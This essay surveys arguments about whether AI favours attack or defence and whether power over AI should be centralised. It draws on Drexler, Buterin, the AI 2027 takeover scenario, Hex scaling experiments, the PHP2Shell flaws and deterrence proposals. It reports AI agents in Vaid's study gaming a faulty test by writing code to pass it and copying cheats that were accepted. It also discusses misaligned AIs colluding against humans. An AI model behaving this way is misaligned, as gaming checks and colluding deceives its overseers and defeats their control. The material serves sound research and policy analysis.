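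In a series of essays on great powers, Drexler considers whether those capabilities could stop an attack. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) gives each of two powers a choice between seeking defensive stability and seeking domination. If both choose stability, each gets 95 points. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both do, either might gain or lose 100. A power that expects to win such a race with probability *p* averages 200*p* − 100 points, so racing beats mutual stability only if the power is more than 97.5 percent sure of winning. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argues that nobody can be so confident, since neither side knows what the other has built or stolen, or how AI weapons would perform in a real war.

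However, the same figures describe a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival cooperates, racing for domination is worth 100 and cooperating is worth 95. If the rival races, cooperating means a certain loss of 100, while racing offers a chance of winning. Each side is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, unless it can see and respond to what the other is building. Drexler proposes inspections that reveal whether weapons are defensive without exposing other secrets. He relies on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that states can best escape an arms race when defense has the advantage and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Drexler thinks advanced AI could create both conditions.

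In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), Drexler doesn't expect governments to accept this soon. He describes an arms race that continues until uncertainty frightens leaders into reconsidering. They then turn to defensive plans that analysts have already prepared. A government that sees the opportunity first can press its rival to follow. Drexler prefers that it use warnings rather than threats, because an uncontrolled race endangers the rival whether or not anyone sets out to punish it.

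Timing is a serious problem for the plan. Drexler expects provably secure software first, then better inspection, then a vast increase in manufacturing. Defensive systems deployed on an overwhelming scale come last, because they depend on all the others. The world may therefore pass through a period with powerful offensive AI and incomplete defenses. Drexler warns that a state that thinks it is losing might strike during that period, for example by exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to disable its rival's data centers.

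Drexler also concedes that AI can stop an attack only if it is in the right place. Stopping an engineered pandemic might require AIs that monitor every gene-synthesis machine in the world and can intervene. Such a system would be defensive, but it would also give great power to whoever ran it, and Drexler accepts that it sounds dystopian. He hopes that AI can also help govern how people use such power.

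### Building defenses before the attack

Buterin is especially wary of defenses that depend on one controller. In 2023 he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. It covers physical protection, protection against disease, computer security, and tools that help people resist manipulation. In January 2025 he added that these defenses might not be ready in time for superintelligence. As a fallback, he suggested building AI hardware so that international bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. The chips would need new authorization every week, and nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing them all.

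In July 2025, Buterin applied d/acc to a specific attack in an essay on AI 2027, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, triggers the diseases with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduces Buterin's essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

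Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike abilities but leaves everyone else's defenses about where they are today. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Buterin says this would stop even measles, in which one case typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. But he gives the overall range as 10 to 20, and a tenfold reduction would leave measles spreading, while an engineered disease might be worse.

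He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers when no one else has it, but developers with the same AI can find the flaws before releasing the software. A person facing a superhuman persuader could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to analyze what the persuader says.

Strong defenses in one domain can compensate for weak ones in another. Buterin admits that air filters would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But an attacker forced to rely on drones would lose the chance of a sudden, clean victory, and an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk a messy war. This partly answers the argument that an attacker needs only one weak front, and the answer is strongest when the attacker has a lot to lose.

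Buterin concludes that defense becomes unrealistic when one project gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power, and opposes racing to give one country or company control. He still favors slowing the most advanced AI, preferably through a hardware treaty that covers militaries. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a dangerous AI could take over a worldwide system built to hunt down threats.

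Kokotajlo partly agrees. He also opposes building a single AI hegemon, and accepts that a friendly superintelligence with a technology company behind it could prepare for any particular attack, such as the bioweapon, and defeat it. But he expects no such rival to exist in time. The leading companies would have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business, and AIs six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. But at least one would still need an aligned AI, and he thinks the extra work of aligning it would probably put that company more than three months behind.

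Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, replied in the comments that six months matters little when an AI takeover and the construction of physical defenses would both take years. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's timing model, though, long delays on both sides protect a laggard only if they slow the attacker at least six months more than the defender.

Kokotajlo also points out that a country can survive the first strike and still lose the war. France, for example, might protect its electricity grid from hackers but lose to an army of robots built by the combined industries of the United States and China. He compares Buterin's approach to giving everyone body armor to prevent murder, when in practice societies rely on police to catch murderers. He thinks offense generally beats defense in AI, but unlike the supporters of a single dominant project, he concludes that AGI should be regulated internationally.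 He thinks such regulation could work even if offense has the advantage.

The commenters also disagreed about what several misaligned AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, expected them to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson suggested that one of them might instead betray the others to humans in return for a share of future resources. Humans can offer such a deal through courts and contracts that they already respect, whereas AIs plotting a coup have to trust conspirators who are breaking the rules. Finnveden agreed that humans should try to make such deals but doubted that they would offer enough. He also thought that humans might eventually be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others.

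## Where the two sides disagree, the evidence, and what follows for centralization

Whether humans can count on rival AIs for protection depends on how much advantage a small lead gives, whether defenses arrive in time, and whether the AIs would expose one another's misconduct or join in. Nobody can test this on superintelligences yet, so the evidence comes from board games, the history of war, computer security and experiments with current AI agents.

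### Can a small lead or a small force win?

Kokotajlo thinks AIs six months behind the leader would probably lose, while Davidson thinks a six-month gap matters little. An experiment with the board game Hex offers one way to measure a lead. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AI models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games.

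Until play became perfect, each side's chance of winning roughly equaled its share of the computing power. An AI with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. By the same rule, a rogue AI with 1% of the total would win 1% of contests, but its chance of winning at least one of 100 independent contests would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The lottery slightly overstates the weaker side's chances. Jones found that a tenfold increase in computing power was worth about 500 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to predict who will win. At that rate, an AI with 1 percent of the computing power would win only about 0.3 percent of games and have about a 27 percent chance of winning at least one of 100 games. Even a 27 percent chance is far too high if a single win means taking over the world. But both calculations assume that a rogue AI survives its defeats and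 that defenders learn nothing from them. They are a better fit for a world where many developers each build a dangerous AI than for one where a single AI keeps trying.

The same rule gives a rough idea of how much a lead of several months matters. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If investment were all that mattered, a developer one year behind would have half the leader's resources and win a third of the games, and a developer six months behind would win about 41 percent. Neither lead is close to a decisive strategic advantage. But if AIs made AI research ten times faster, six months would bring five years of progress at the old rate. If that progress were equivalent to five doublings of resources, the follower would win only about 3 percent of games. Kokotajlo and Davidson could therefore agree about Hex and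 still disagree about how much a six-month lead matters, because they expect different amounts of progress in that time.

A follower can also make up for a weaker AI by running it with more computing power. On the 9×9 board, an AI with a tenth of its opponent's training could match it by using about 15 times as much computing power during play. Performance rose smoothly with computing power, without the jumps that a sudden insight might cause. This fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectations, though Jones warns that the smoothness may be specific to Hex and that the match with the lottery may be "serendipity". *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

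These are all symmetric games with fixed rules. In Hex the player who moves first has an advantage, so Jones had each pair of AIs swap colors to cancel it. That makes sense for measuring skill, but the dispute over offense and defense is largely about the value of striking first. The experiments suggest that greater resources can make up for lower intelligence when both sides have the same weapons, but they give no evidence about whether a superintelligence could find a weapon that its opponents lack.

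### Does defense catch up?

Garfinkel and Dafoe give a reason to expect that defense will eventually catch up, at least in software. In their model, a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and patches *D*. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*) usable flaws. If a program has ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. Better AI tools, like more investment, help both sides find more flaws, so they could help attackers for a while and then help defenders.

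Defenders would do better still if both sides used similar AIs, because the AIs would tend to find the same flaws, and defenders would patch any flaw that both sides found. But the model assumes that patching is immediate and that programmers add no new flaws.

The pattern also requires that defenders can cover every weak point, and that covering a weak point makes it safe. Missile defense probably doesn't meet both conditions. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its missile, and the defender has one interceptor per missile, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of a hundred. Growth on both sides therefore helps the attacker. The defender could avoid this by launching many more interceptors, but they would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate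 and stop several attackers in turn.

Unlike the flaws in a program, which are finite in number, a superintelligence's options for attack may keep growing as it invents weapons, so defenders might never cover them all.

History might still be reassuring. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes. Part of his evidence is that death rates in war show no long-run trend over centuries of new military technology. An attacker usually has to defend itself later against rivals who copy its weapons, which gives it a strong reason to look for defenses.

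O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that death rates don't measure the balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and they suggest less stability, since Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land. A steady average also doesn't prevent a stronger society from destroying a weaker one. A misaligned AI would need an advantage only long enough to take power, and it might never have to defend itself against its own weapons if they harm only living things.

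O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter replied that older wars could be just as destructive for the countries involved. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population, but barely affected the world total. This suggests that wars have mainly become more global, and O'Keefe accepted the point. That trend still weakens the hope that distant countries would survive a war between AIs.

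### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, working with AI, built attacks that exploited them, then told the foundation that maintains PHP. Emergency patches came out on October 21. OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

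Here the AI did what an attacker would do, turning bugs that looked harmless into a way to take over servers. This helped defense because the people using the AI wanted the flaws fixed.

Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a suspicious request that reached the security firm's decoy servers about 16 hours before the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity soon after their release. But around October 26 the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew only of successful attacks on decoy servers and had seen no evidence of real breaches. The flaws were very hard to exploit, the public attack programs didn't seem to work, and the two teams with working versions had kept them private. On October 30 Whittaker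 wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

Later reports are less clear. Ferreira (2026) described a new attack in early November as ravaging servers (*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). Arghire (2026) reported that a new flaw reopened the same route into PHP later that month (*phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). In December, Irei (2026) asked whether defenders had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*).

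The first weeks support Christiano's and Buterin's hope that defenders with strong AI can remove easy opportunities before attackers use them. But luck and secrecy also helped the defenders. PHP runs on websites, old routers and office equipment, and many owners will be slow to update. More importantly, the people who first learned how to exploit the flaws chose to report them. A misaligned AI with a large lead would keep such a discovery to itself, and defenders might learn of it only when the attack began.

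### Will AIs check one another or join together?

If defenders rely on AIs to report one another, it matters whether misconduct spreads among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the bad test. Agents cheated if they broke their instructions and wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

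Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time in the first experiment. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When the instructions mentioned that code passing the tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, so nobody had to plant the first cheat in these teams.

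In another experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and one agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters was only 12 percent by the end.

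Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for a multipolar outcome depends on AIs failing independently, which is less likely if they copy bad behavior from each other. But every agent in the networks was a copy of the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid notes that a different study found an earlier Claude model more willing to copy cheats than an OpenAI model was. AIs might therefore fail more independently in a world with several developers, though nobody can assume that any one developer's models will stay honest.

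The experiments also give some support to Drexler's idea of assigning AIs opposing roles. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as many of the cheaters. But it often failed to stop cheating from spreading, since 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it, nearly always after the reviewer had rejected it. Warnings from an honest agent were less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, with 82 percent of agents cheating after the warning, compared with 20 percent when it hadn't.

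The agents copied a method that worked. They had no reason to bargain or to hide a shared plan from humans, so none of this is evidence of a conspiracy. The habit also did not persist in some settings, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule once their networks moved on to a second problem. A group of AIs can still fail together without planning to, as these agents did. But agents that imitate their neighbors are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's worry, which is that superintelligences will cooperate against humans because they calculate that they will gain by it.

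### Why offense dominance does not settle policy

People who agree that attack has the advantage still disagree about whether to centralize power. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says AI often favors offense in biology and against critical infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than new diseases, and operators can leave power and water systems unpatched for years because they can't shut them down. But the paper calls its plan the Multipolar Strategy and opposes any project that seeks a monopoly on superintelligence.

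Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, depends on sabotage being easy. If one state seemed close to a monopoly, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training data, attack its cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at its data centers. Knowing this, no state would try for a monopoly. They argue that moving data centers underground would add years to construction and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. In this plan, offense dominance preserves a multipolar world because a strong defense could help one state to dominate.

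In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when its rival had come close enough to superintelligence to justify a war, so either might start one by mistake. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack.

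Sabotage also does little against terrorists, who may have no data centers to lose. To address that threat, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends limiting who holds dangerous AI. States would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models against theft, and technology that favors defense would spread freely while catastrophic technology that favors offense would not. That last rule is difficult to apply because one AI can serve both defense and offense. For example, the ability that let researchers fix PHP would also have let criminals attack it.

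Some people conclude that only a central authority can control weapons that nobody can defend against, because every additional holder adds risk. Suppose each holder has a 0.1 percent chance of using such a weapon in a given year. With nine holders, about the number of nuclear states, the yearly risk would be about 0.9 percent. With a thousand, it would be about 63 percent. This is a strong argument for limiting the number of holders, but a much weaker one for allowing only one. Going from nine holders to one would remove less than a percentage point of yearly risk, and humanity would have to trust the remaining holder indefinitely. The case for a single authority is stronger if even nine holders would probably be reckless, or if a small group couldn't agree to stop others from joining it.

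Offense-dominant weapons might also protect the weak. The United States has far stronger conventional forces than North Korea but can't safely impose its will, because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a world of superintelligences, a small state with a similar weapon might deter a larger one from taking everything. If a few leaders controlled all the superintelligences, one who cared about ordinary people might protect them from the others by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence requires that the weapon survive a first strike and that the stronger side care about something the weapon can destroy. Bensinger pointed out that an AI might not care about any such thing. Ordinary people without weapons would also depend on the goodwill of someone who had them.

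Security scholars disagree about whether offense dominance is bad for peace. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument by James Fearon that offense dominance can make the results of war harder to predict, which may discourage cautious leaders from starting one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and do little damage. That last result would not apply to an AI war that killed everyone, even if the war were short.

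Mazarr proposes to deter attacks without a central ruler or threats of sabotage. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would watch each other closely. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers to remain vulnerable, but Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them, and to prepare society to keep functioning during disasters. Each country would keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, which Mazarr thinks is what kept the nuclear peace.

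The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains an absolute advantage. Mazarr thinks neither government currently expects such a sudden advantage. If that's right, even modest defenses could deter an attack. An attacker that would gain 10 points by succeeding and lose 90 by failing should attack only if its chance of failure is below 10 percent. But a sudden leap could make one AI nearly certain to win, and the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter an AI that could destroy everyone able to retaliate.
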